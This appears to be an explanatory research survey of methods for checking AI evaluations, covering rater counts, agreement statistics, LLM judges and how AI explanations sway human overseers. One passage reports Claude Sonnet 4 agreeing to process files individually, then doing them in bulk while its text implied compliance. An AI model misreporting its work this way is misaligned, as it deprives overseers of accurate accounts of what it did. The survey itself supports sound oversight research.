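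### More items or more judges

With a fixed budget, every extra judge per item means fewer items. Suppose researchers want to estimate the average quality of a method's descriptions. If N is the number of descriptions and K is the number of judges for each one, the variance of the estimate is:

(B + W/K)/N = (K × B + W)/(N × K)

B is the variance between items and W is the variance between judges on the same item. For a given total number of ratings, N × K, the standard error is lowest when each item has one judge (K = 1). If B and W are equal, 900 descriptions with one judge each give a standard error about 30% smaller than 300 descriptions with three judges each.

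*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared studies that collected one rating for each document with studies that collected two ratings for each of half as many documents. The studies with one rating per document ranked the competing systems more consistently. However, the data had only three ratings per item, so the researchers could not test large groups of judges.

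Other simulations support using many more judges. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used seven real datasets to simulate comparisons between two AI models. For a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings per item could give more reproducible results than fewer ratings on more items.

The best balance between items and judges depends on what researchers measure, so these findings conflict less than they seem to. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes simulations first reported in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), which varied the number of items from 100 to 50,000 and the judges per item from 1 to 500. Adding items helped more than adding judges when researchers measured how often a model matched the majority verdict. When they measured how well it matched the whole range of opinion, adding judges helped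 more, and they often needed over 10 per item. With the right balance, about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough.

If 6 out of 10 people find one label clear and 9 out of 10 find another clear, both labels get the same majority verdict. Researchers need many judges per label to see this difference in agreement.

Much of the data in these simulations was about subjects on which people can reasonably disagree, such as toxic comments and the safety of chatbot conversations. When judges decide whether an image contains a lizard, most disagreement is error, and the range of opinion matters less. More than 10 judges per item may therefore be excessive for checking whether a description is accurate, but useful for learning whether people find it clear.

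Researchers also have to account for the same person rating many items, because a strict judge tends to be strict on all of them. As a result, 100 ratings from 5 people contain less information about how other people would judge than 100 ratings from 100 people. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took judges' individual habits into account, the best number of judges per item rose from 40 to 100 for a set of chatbot conversations. For a set of social media comments, it rose from 9 to 20 when separate groups of judges rated separate batches. Differences between the groups then add to the differences between items, so researchers need more ratings for the same precision.

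For rare concepts, one judge per image is a poor choice even when the aim is an accurate average, because false positives affect the correlation no matter how many images are added. Researchers need either several answers per image or a correction for a known error rate. In the published study's test, fewer judges per image worked better on small budgets and more worked better on large ones. Three judges per image was among the best choices at a budget of about $2.20 per description.

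Researchers could collect fewer answers by asking each later judge only about images that all the earlier judges accepted. In the lizard example, with three judges and an error rate of 13%, this would take about 1,160 answers instead of 3,000. The same images would still get three yes answers, including about 7 of the 10 lizards and 2 false positives. But the later judges would see only images that someone had already accepted, so researchers would need a separate random sample, with several judges per image, to measure agreement.

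They could also ask experts about some items and crowd workers about many more. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) describes a way to combine the two kinds of answer and its use in evaluating models in service at Meta. For neuron descriptions, experts would help most if they judged some images that crowd workers had unanimously accepted, such as the salamanders, because the crowd workers' agreement would not reveal the mistake.

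## Checking an automated judge against human judges

A large sparse autoencoder has far more features than people can check, so researchers often have both people and a language model judge the same sample. If the two sets of answers match well enough, the model judges the rest.

This procedure depends on several conditions:

- People agree with each other. If two people often give opposite verdicts on the same label, no model can match both.
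- The sample resembles the rest of the material.
- People and the model answer the same question using the same evidence, and neither sees the other's answers.
- The sample includes enough cases of the rare answer. In the *Pander Score* study, the automated judge matched people on most prompts but caught none of those they had flagged.

Suppose a model matches people on 95% of concrete labels but only 70% of abstract ones. If the sample contains only concrete labels and half of the remaining labels are abstract, the researchers will expect 95% agreement on the remaining labels but get about 82%.

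### A 97% match with a correlation of 0.74

In *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the three people who each made 450 predictions were checking an automated judge. For each feature, one language model read 15 passages that activated it and wrote a label. GPT-5-mini then used the label to predict which of 15 new passages would activate the feature. The three people did both steps themselves for 30 features in total, drawn from two kinds of sparse autoencoder at five sparsity settings.

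The human judges' predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.8%, 96.7% and 97.6% of the time, an average of 97.3%. The researchers also calculated a score for each feature. The correlations between the human and automated scores were 0.74, 0.63 and 0.86, an average of 0.74.

Both results can be true because the match counts individual predictions, while the correlation depends on how much the features' scores vary. Each person differed from the model on only 10 to 15 of the 450 predictions. But the scores probably varied little too, since features in the main experiments averaged about 0.92, or roughly 14 correct predictions out of 15.

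Suppose a person and the model differ on 12 predictions, each for a different feature. If the standard deviation of the features' scores is 0.9 predictions, these differences lower the correlation to about 0.74. If the standard deviation is 3 predictions, they lower it only to about 0.98.

The match is a better guide to whether the model will make the same prediction as a person about one passage. The correlation matters more for ranking features, and with 30 features its 95% confidence interval is about 0.52 to 0.87. Neither figure shows that the judge can rank good methods. Four of the five methods in the paper had average scores between 0.912 and 0.924, so they differed by less than a fifth of one prediction per feature.

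Jin and colleagues don't report how often the three people agreed with each other. If all three judged the same passages, any two of them must have agreed on at least 94%, because they could differ only on passages where one of them also differed from the model.

The people wrote their own labels before predicting, so the match doesn't show that they would have accepted the model's labels. The people and the model also both wrote their labels from passages that activated the feature, so they could have made the same mistake, as with the label about buffers.

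### Agreement on scores but not on reasons

In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested 24 language models in 904 scenarios designed to put them under pressure. In one, a user with a flawed business plan claims startup experience to make the model drop its criticism. Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5 and noted which desired and problematic behaviours it contained.

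To check these scores, 50 people rated 50 conversations, with five people rating each one. The researchers chose 12 conversations that Claude had scored 5, eight that it had scored 1 or 2, and 30 that it had scored 3 or 4. Krippendorff's alpha among the people was 0.73. Their average scores correlated with Claude's at 0.84 and differed from Claude's by 0.54 points on average.

When the researchers sorted the scores into pass (4 or 5), borderline (3) and fail (1 or 2), people and Claude agreed on only 70% of conversations. People disagreed with each other most about borderline cases, where the standard deviation of their scores was 1.01, compared with 0.33 for failures. This matters because the study reports the share of conversations each model passes, which depends on telling a 3 from a 4.

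The 70% applies to a sample with many borderline cases. Suppose agreement was 95% on the 20 clear cases and 53% on the 30 borderline ones. If clear cases made up 70% of the full set, overall agreement on that set would be about 82%. Researchers can oversample borderline cases, but they should report agreement for each group and weight each group by its share of the full set when estimating overall agreement.

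Agreement on reasons was weaker. Petrova and Burden compared the behaviours Claude noted with those that most of the five people noted, using F1, which is the same as agreement on positives. F1 was 0.69 for desired behaviours but only 0.11 for problematic ones. Few conversations may have contained problematic behaviours, which would make the second figure unstable. The researchers suggest that unclear criteria or the rating interface could also explain the low score.

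Someone who only wants to rank models may not need Claude's reasons. But a developer who tries to fix a problem Claude noted may be working on something most people didn't see.

### When people disagree with each other

Disagreement among people limits how closely even an ideal automated judge can match them. Suppose a judge always gives the average score that a very large group of people would give. Its correlation with the average of a few people will still be below 1, because the smaller group's average contains errors. The highest correlation to expect is about √R, where R is the reliability of the smaller group's average, calculated with the Spearman–Brown formula.

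In Petrova and Burden's study, an alpha of 0.73 with five people per conversation gives R = 0.93, so an ideal judge's correlation with the human average would be about 0.96. Claude's was 0.84, so errors in the human average explain only part of its distance from a perfect 1.

*EduIllustrate* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied text-and-diagram explanations of school science and mathematics problems. Twenty graduate students in science or education scored 30 explanations for seven qualities on a three-level scale. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored the same explanations. The last two columns of the table, calculated from alpha, show the highest correlation that could be expected from an ideal judge.

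| Quality | Alpha among people | Correlation with Gemini | Limit against one person | Limit against the average of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Diagram fits the problem | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Clear typography | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Teaching effectiveness | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Text and diagrams work together | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
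| Consistent visual style | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Layout of diagrams | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

Gemini's ratings matched people's best on the qualities that people agreed about most. Whether human disagreement explains the low correlations depends on how the researchers calculated them, which the main text doesn't specify. If they compared Gemini with individual raters, its correlation of 0.47 for visual style is close to the limit of 0.55. If they compared it with the average of all 20 raters, the limit is 0.95 and Gemini did poorly.

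Bi and colleagues think the definitions of the two weakest qualities were unclear, and that Gemini missed flaws that people readily see, such as overlapping labels. The second explanation doesn't quite fit the low alpha for layout, since people who all saw the same flaws might be expected to agree more. They may have seen the flaws but disagreed about how serious they were.

A narrow range of scores could have lowered both figures for visual style. Gemini gave the ten models that wrote explanations average scores of only 82% to 92% for style, compared with 24% to 87% for how well their diagrams fitted the problem.

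Validating one automated judge doesn't validate another. When GPT-5 rescored 120 explanations, its overall scores had a rank correlation of only 0.43 with Gemini's. For typography, where Gemini had matched people well, the correlation was 0.12. GPT-5 also ranked its own explanations first among those from five models, while Gemini ranked them last.

If a study doesn't report how well its human judges agreed with each other, a poor match between their scores and an automated judge's is hard to interpret. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had three researchers check an automated judge's scores for explanations of image classifications. Two of the three scored each of 192 explanations on nine qualities. The correlation between the human and automated scores ranged from 0.74 for whether an explanation covered what was in the image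 to 0.23 for whether it counted things correctly.

The paper says that people found counting difficult to judge consistently, and that the automated judge did not cause the low correlation. But it omits agreement between the people because different pairs had rated different mixes of explanations. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the mismatch came from people disagreeing with each other. Two automated judges' scores for counting also had a correlation of only 0.17, so a different model would probably have given quite different scores.

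Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also report a measure that gives the automated judge three-quarters credit when its score is one point away from a person's. The judge got 0.92 on this measure for conciseness, although the correlation was only 0.50. Nearly every explanation got a high score for conciseness, so a judge that always answered 5 would probably have done about as well on this measure.

### The alternative annotator test

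Instead of asking whether a correlation is high enough, researchers can compare the model with a person doing the same job. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to do this with at least three people:

1. Leave one person out.
2. For each item, check whether the model or that person agrees better with the others. A tie counts for both.
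3. Calculate how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of using a model.
5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Suppose Judges A and B accept a label, Judge C rejects it, and the model accepts it. When C is left out, the model agrees with both A and B while C agrees with neither, so the model does better than C. When A is left out, the model and A both agree with B but not with C, so they tie.

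Now suppose the model does better than C on 15 of 100 labels, C does better on 10, and they tie on 75. The model does at least as well as C on 90% of labels, and C does at least as well as the model on 85%. With ε = 0.1 and a standard error of 0.05, the test statistic is (0.85 − 0.90 − 0.1)/0.05 = −3, so the model wins against C.

The size of the allowance can change the result. Calderon and colleagues use 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs more. If an expert did better on 15 labels and the model did better on 5, the model would still win with an allowance of 0.2. With the same result against all three experts, it would pass the test even though it did worse than each of them three times as often as it did better. Researchers who need a model as good as an expert should therefore use a smaller allowance.

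The results also depended on the question. For photographs of skin lesions, every model they tried passed on questions about colour but struggled with questions about shape, so a model needs to be tested on each question separately.

#### When different people judge different items

The original test compares the model with each person separately, so each person has to judge many items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and three human answers for each, replaces one of the three with the model's answer, and compares alpha before and after. The model passes if any drop in alpha is reliably within a small allowance, which by default is 10% of 1 − alpha, or 0.04 when alpha is 0.60.

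The researchers tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the standard prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 cases (35%). They passed in 95 cases (47%) when the researchers counted a pass with any of up to five prompting methods. Part of this increase may be luck, because each extra prompt gives a model another chance to pass.

On one dataset with known answers, people were right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

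High human agreement doesn't guarantee that a model will pass. People had an alpha of 0.90 on a dataset about loneliness, but every model failed. Very low agreement can make the test too easy. If one of three answers is random, only one of the three pairs of answers still reflects agreement, so alpha falls to about a third of its original value. When human alpha is 0.30, it falls by 0.20, which exceeds the allowance of 0.07. But a human alpha of 0.09 falls by only 0.06, which is within the allowance of 0.09, so a model that answers at random could pass. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2.

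Calderon and colleagues explain that the model usually fails the original test when people are inconsistent, because it is then hard to show that either the model or the excluded person agrees better with the others.

Both tests use the other people's answers as the standard, so a model can pass by making the same mistakes as most people and may fail if it corrects them.

### Scores that change with the passages

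A model can match people on the passages they both saw and still give a feature a very different score on other passages. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, an ICML conference paper, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored features from two language models with four automated tests. They aimed for about 250 features per experiment and changed one part of the procedure at a time, but always used the same scoring model.

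The table gives the ICC for each test when one choice changed. An ICC near 1 means the same features scored high or low each time. The first figure in each cell is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B, a larger model.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
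| Collection the passages came from | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Model that wrote the label | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

In simulation, a model predicts how active the feature is on each token. Purity measures whether only the labelled concept activates the feature strongly.

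The random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on the smaller model, while the type of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The ten features with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores on one random set of passages overlapped with the top ten on another set about as much as expected by chance.

Score differences between text collections are harder to interpret, because a feature that responds to computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But scores were also unstable between two collections of general web text.

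These results are most worrying for anyone who picks out individual features. Average scores over many features were more stable, so comparing two sparse autoencoders on the same passages may still be sound. But average simulation scores on the smaller model ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on the collection, so averages from different papers may not be comparable.

Fuzzing agreed fairly well with human ratings in the study by Paulo and colleagues, but here it was unstable even when only the wording of the label changed. Agreement with human ratings in one study therefore doesn't show that a test is repeatable.

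Averaging each feature's scores over several random sets of passages would make them more reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, detection would need about 14 sets to reach a reliability of 0.75 on the smaller model and about 40 on the larger one. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with new passages before interpreting any differences, and treating an ICC below 0.5 as a warning.

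### Scores that don't require reading the explanation

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a problem that repeated scoring would not reveal. Neuronpedia, a public website about features, stores results from fuzzing tests, in which a language model decides whether the marked tokens in a passage fit a label.

The number of marks often revealed whether a passage activated the feature. In passages that did, the software marked only the strongly active tokens, an average of 1.9 per passage. In the others, it set the number of marks by counting weakly active tokens as well, for an average of 3.6.

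Chen tested a rule that only counted marks and ignored the label and the text. The rule was given the number of marks that the non-activating passages had. Across 1,001 stored runs for 500 features, its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on activating and non-activating passages) was 96.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the labels. A version that had to infer the number of marks reached 90.2% on another 500 features, compared with 84.4% for the language models.

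This doesn't mean the language models were counting marks. When Chen removed the clue and reran one of them, its accuracy changed by only 0.1 percentage points. Chen also found no proof that published rankings of features or methods were wrong. But a high score on these passages is weak evidence that a label is good, since a rule that doesn't use the label can score higher.

People could notice such clues too. If judges learn that passages with many marks are usually wrong, they may match the model closely even when the label is poor.

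Control items with another feature's label can show whether a judge uses the labels at all. On passages without the position and mark clues, one automated judge's predictions of activity correlated with the real activity at 0.33 on average when it saw the right label, and at 0.01 when it saw another feature's label. Chen recommends reporting the best score a rule can reach without the explanation, and choosing the marks the same way for both kinds of passage.

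### What sample justifies handing over the work

A reasonable minimum for each question is 100 items with answers from at least three people. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a model that was more accurate than people passed 88% of the time with 100 items and 98% with 200. Yes-or-no questions need more items. The 30 features in *C²R*, the 30 explanations of school problems and the 50 conversations all fall short of 100 items, although the last two had more people per item.

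If human judges agree poorly, researchers should check whether the question is clear before adding more judges. If alpha stays below 0.2, they have no good basis for giving the work to an automated judge.

Most of the sample should be a random selection from the material the model will judge. A random sample may contain very few wrong labels, though, so researchers should check extra items that the model rejected. Suppose a model judges 10,000 labels and rejects 500. People check 100 rejected labels and find 80 wrong. They also check 200 accepted labels and find 4 wrong.

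Scaled up, this gives about 400 wrong labels that the model caught and 190 that it missed, so it caught about 68%. But 4 out of 200 is a very uncertain estimate, and that uncertainty alone means the model may have caught anywhere from 45% to 88% of the wrong labels. If people checked 1,000 accepted labels and found 20 wrong, the range would narrow to between 58% and 77%. A sample of 100 may be enough to show that a model agrees with people about as well as another person would, but it is far too small to show that the model rarely misses a wrong label.

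The sample should also include labels of every kind, from single words to abstract concepts, and passages with weak as well as strong activations. Researchers should choose the judge's model and prompt using one set of items and test them on another. They should also compare average scores, because automated judges often give higher scores than people and a correlation would not show this difference.

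The result applies only to the model, prompt, question and kind of material that people checked. If any of these change, people need to judge a new sample. Even without a known change, it is worth having them check a few random items from each new batch, because the material may differ from the original sample.

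## What agreement tells an overseer about accuracy

Suppose two people check 100 feature labels and give the same yes-or-no verdict on 80. Exactly one of them is right on each of the 20 labels where they differ, and at best both are right on the other 80. Their average accuracy is therefore at most (80 + 20/2)/100, or 90%. In general, if they agree on a share p of the labels, their average accuracy is at most (1 + p)/2.

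Agreement sets no useful minimum. The two people could be wrong about all 80 labels, and their average accuracy would then be only 10%.

| Agreement | Highest possible average accuracy | Lowest possible average accuracy | Accuracy if mistakes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 20% | 72% |
| 80% | 90% | 10% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% | 5% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The last column assumes that the judges are equally accurate, do better than chance, and are as likely to be wrong about one item as another.

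An overseer can learn more about accuracy from low agreement than from high agreement. If two judges agree 60% of the time, their average accuracy can't be above 80%, because at most one of them is right when they disagree. This limit holds even when there are more than two possible answers. Perfect agreement doesn't rule out any level of accuracy. The researchers in Liu and colleagues' study agreed on 70% of their labels for the type of connection, so if each connection has one correct type, their average accuracy was at most 85%.

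When judges make the same mistakes, their accuracy can be well below the figure in the last column. Suppose two judges check 100 labels. They both accept 20 wrong labels, disagree about another 20, and are both right about the remaining 60. They agree on 80% of the labels but are right about only 70% on average. An overseer who assumed their mistakes were independent would estimate their accuracy at 89%.

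### Crowd workers checking an AI's facts

To measure shared errors, researchers need questions whose answers they know. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used 1,918 sentences that Google's chatbot had written in reply to users. A typical example is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae. Crowd workers researched each sentence online and decided whether it was accurate, with about 5.5 ratings per sentence. An AI system did the same task by searching the web, selecting quotations and reasoning about them. The researchers took the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as the correct answer.

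| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with the crowd's majority verdict where the AI's confidence is low | 89.3% |
| The same, but the crowd also sees evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

If five judges are each right 75.1% of the time and make independent mistakes, at least three of them will be right about 90% of the time. The crowd's majority was right only 80.6% of the time, so people's mistakes must have clustered on the same sentences.

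Suppose, for example, that one sentence in five is misleading, and each judge has only a 20% chance of judging it correctly. On the other sentences, each judge is right 89% of the time. Average accuracy is still 75%, but a majority of five judges is right only about 80% of the time.

Two of these judges would agree on 78% of sentences, compared with 63% if they were equally likely to be wrong about every sentence. When errors cluster on the same sentences, agreement therefore rises and the majority is right less often, even though each judge's accuracy is the same in both cases.

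The comparison with 90% is approximate because the number of ratings varied between sentences and the researchers counted ties as "inaccurate". Raters could also choose "unsupported" or "disputed", which the researchers later merged with "inaccurate". If they took the most common answer before merging, two votes for "accurate" could have beaten three votes split among the other options. An appendix gives a higher figure for the same majority vote, 84.7%, which would mean less clustering but is still below 90%.

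The trained raters' verdicts are also based on agreement. If all three made the same mistake as the crowd, the study would count the crowd's answer as correct. The researchers reviewed some of these verdicts and found them very accurate.

People improved on the AI because they did better where it was unsure. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the crowd's majority was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

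### Evidence without verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work, each with a separate group of about 72 people, while a tenth group worked alone. This table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the ten groups. The 45% follows from the other published figures.

| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 sentences |
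|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |

Quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. The researchers suggest the quotations may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. People who saw only the quotations still had to reach a conclusion themselves.

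People who also saw the reasoning and the verdict tended to follow them. This helped more when the AI was right, but it made people much less accurate when the AI was wrong, and the overall gain was not statistically significant. Neither warnings that the verdict might be wrong nor a bonus for accurate answers prevented this. A version with two opposing arguments avoided the harm but did not help. It gave people twice as much text as any other version, so they may have ignored it.

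Seeing the verdict probably also made people agree more. If their mistakes were otherwise independent, the figures in the table imply that two people would agree on about 57% of sentences when working alone, 62% with quotations and 66% with both quotations and the verdict. Someone who chose the procedure with the highest agreement would therefore include the verdict, although people were more accurate with quotations alone.

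The benefit of quotations disappeared as people gained practice. In a later round with the same pool of workers, people working alone were right about 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. When low-confidence sentences were then sent to a majority vote, accuracy was 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. When the display included the AI's verdict and confidence, individual accuracy on the low-confidence sentences fell from 74.1% to 70.0%.

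Practice may also explain part of the 91.3%, which came from a round open to people who had taken part before. The comparison between 67.3% and 73.3% is better evidence that quotations helped, since it came from separate groups working in the same period.

### When all the judges see the same AI answer

An AI answer can raise agreement without making anyone more accurate. Suppose two judges are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes, so they agree on 62.5% of questions. They then see answers from an AI that is also right 75% of the time, and both adopt every one. They now agree on every question but are still right on only 75% of them. With five such judges, the accuracy of a majority vote would fall from about 90% to 75%.

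*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who know that an AI is usually right. In the first study, 192 people each answered four difficult questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. People first gave their own answer, then discussed the question with a chatbot whose initial answer was right for three of the four.

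People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always using the chatbot's answers. On average, the probability they assigned to the chatbot's answer rose from 53% to 81%. It also rose when the chatbot was wrong, but by less.

Half of the participants had first read an AI-written argument for each answer. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs a new test.

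In 72 conversations, people chose the right answer although the chatbot's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, combined information from several questions, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work on a more consistent or deceptive model.

#### More research, more confidence

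In the second study, people had more time and could use the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each one, they gave their own estimate, read an answer from GPT-4 and then researched the question for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, not a significant difference. Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any part of the answer. An answer can contain several true statements and still reach the wrong conclusion.

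Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were also right 73% of the time, but their scores varied much more. The standard deviation was 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for the freelancers who saw only GPT-4's answer. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but we would expect these results if seeing the AI's answer made people's scores more alike without making people more accurate.

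#### An earlier, more hopeful result

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a chatbot did better than either people or the chatbot alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed that study's conversations and found that, on factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up with a wrong one. In a second set of data, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

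If close questioning had exposed the chatbot's errors, longer conversations might have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues think many people instead gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the chatbot. This works while people know things the AI doesn't, so it helps less as AI systems learn more.

Conversation length is weak evidence, since people probably ask more about harder questions. The pattern also did not appear for questions about a long text. The reanalysis makes the hopeful result weaker evidence that people can evaluate an AI's arguments, but it does not show that they can't.

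### Convincing explanations

Judges often see an explanation as well as an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of the two. They gave 27 students visual puzzles, each a pattern with one panel missing. The students answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation.

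| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The answer made students more accurate, while the explanation only made them more confident. But in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people were equally confident whether or not they saw an explanation.

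In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI answered about six in ten correctly. Students who saw only its answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, better than the AI itself. The explanation also helped students correct more of the AI's mistakes, 47.5% compared with 27.5% without it.

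Students can check a verbal argument against a verbal question, which may be harder to do with a visual puzzle. But the two tasks also used different AI models, so the kind of task may not explain the difference. Even in the best group, students left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

Other studies found that explanations made people less able to tell good advice from bad. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and accuracy did not improve.

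Automated judges have the same weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 of them. When a wrong answer came with a plausible explanation, the judges rejected it about 13 percentage points less often on average. Explanations written to persuade had no more effect than ordinary ones. So adding automated judges to a human panel may not remove the errors that plausible explanations cause.

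#### Medical students and doctors

Experience may offer some protection against misleading AI explanations. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made their diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

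Doctors did better in a study described in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics (DBMI). Their accuracy held steady when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing reason. Medical students given the same task deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors.

This fits the view that people resist a wrong explanation when they have their own grounds for an answer. An experienced doctor has seen many patients with the disease. Nobody has comparable experience with the features inside a new language model, so interpretability researchers may be more like the students.

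### When the evidence is missing

Sometimes judges can't reach a correct verdict because they haven't seen the evidence that would settle it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) tested whether AI systems follow instructions about how to do a task, such as opening each of 50 files individually. In ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to do this every time, but then processed the files in bulk.

Nine people without specialist knowledge read what the AI had written in 29 items, without seeing the log of its actions, and judged whether it had followed the instruction. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.130. The AI had complied in 15 of the items, but the majority vote did not classify any of them as compliant.

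That result is worse than guessing. Judges who picked one of the three categories at random would have been right on about five of the 15, and would have missed all 15 only about 0.2% of the time. Most of the judges must have tended to avoid the correct category. Kappa can still be low in that case, because it counts agreement produced by such a tendency as chance.

Low agreement would have been a useful warning here. But if all nine judges had believed the AI's account of what it did, they would have agreed perfectly and recognised all 15 compliant sessions, but also accepted every false claim of compliance. Adding judges or training them better would not give them the missing log.

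Shin also gives a mathematical argument that nobody, human or AI, can detect the gap from text alone. The argument shows that readers can't get more information about an AI's actions than its text contains, but not that the text contains none. Language models that read the same items were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, and 60% at best, so they may have found clues that people missed. Software that read the action logs was right at least 95% of the time.

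Judges who see only a feature's strongest passages are in a similar position.

### When the AI is better than its judges

Agreement with human judges becomes a worse measure of an AI system's accuracy as the system improves. Suppose the judges are right 90% of the time. An AI that is always right will agree with them on 90% of yes-or-no questions, while an AI that copies all their mistakes will agree on 100%. Researchers who choose the AI with the higher agreement will choose the less accurate one.

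In physics, for example, Chandra and colleagues found in *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026) that some AI answers first marked wrong were right and the human solutions were wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test. Graders had rejected the AI's answers to 98 of these questions, and the reviewers attributed 86 of the rejections to faults in the test, 4 to grading errors and only 8 to the AI.

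Removing the 86 faulty questions raised the average score of one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 47% to 79%. Experts had written the questions, and anyone who trusted their answers would have badly underestimated the model.

The experts could find these faults because a physicist can redo a calculation. In mathematics, a computer can do the checking. The program Lean accepts a proof written in its formal language only if every step follows from the rules. If it accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether two mathematicians find the argument convincing. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof.

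Explanations of how a model works have no such checker. Researchers can run the model and measure whether a feature is active on a passage, so they can test part of a label objectively. But no program can settle whether the passage is an example of deception, because that depends on what people mean by the word. There is also no formal rule for deciding when a short label describes a feature completely enough. These questions still need human judgment, so overseers need ways to find the mistakes that judges share.

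### Known answers and independent verdicts

Control items measure accuracy directly. If researchers mix 50 wrong labels into the work and judges reject 45, the judges catch about 90% of mistakes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%, but this estimate applies only to mistakes similar to the ones the researchers added.

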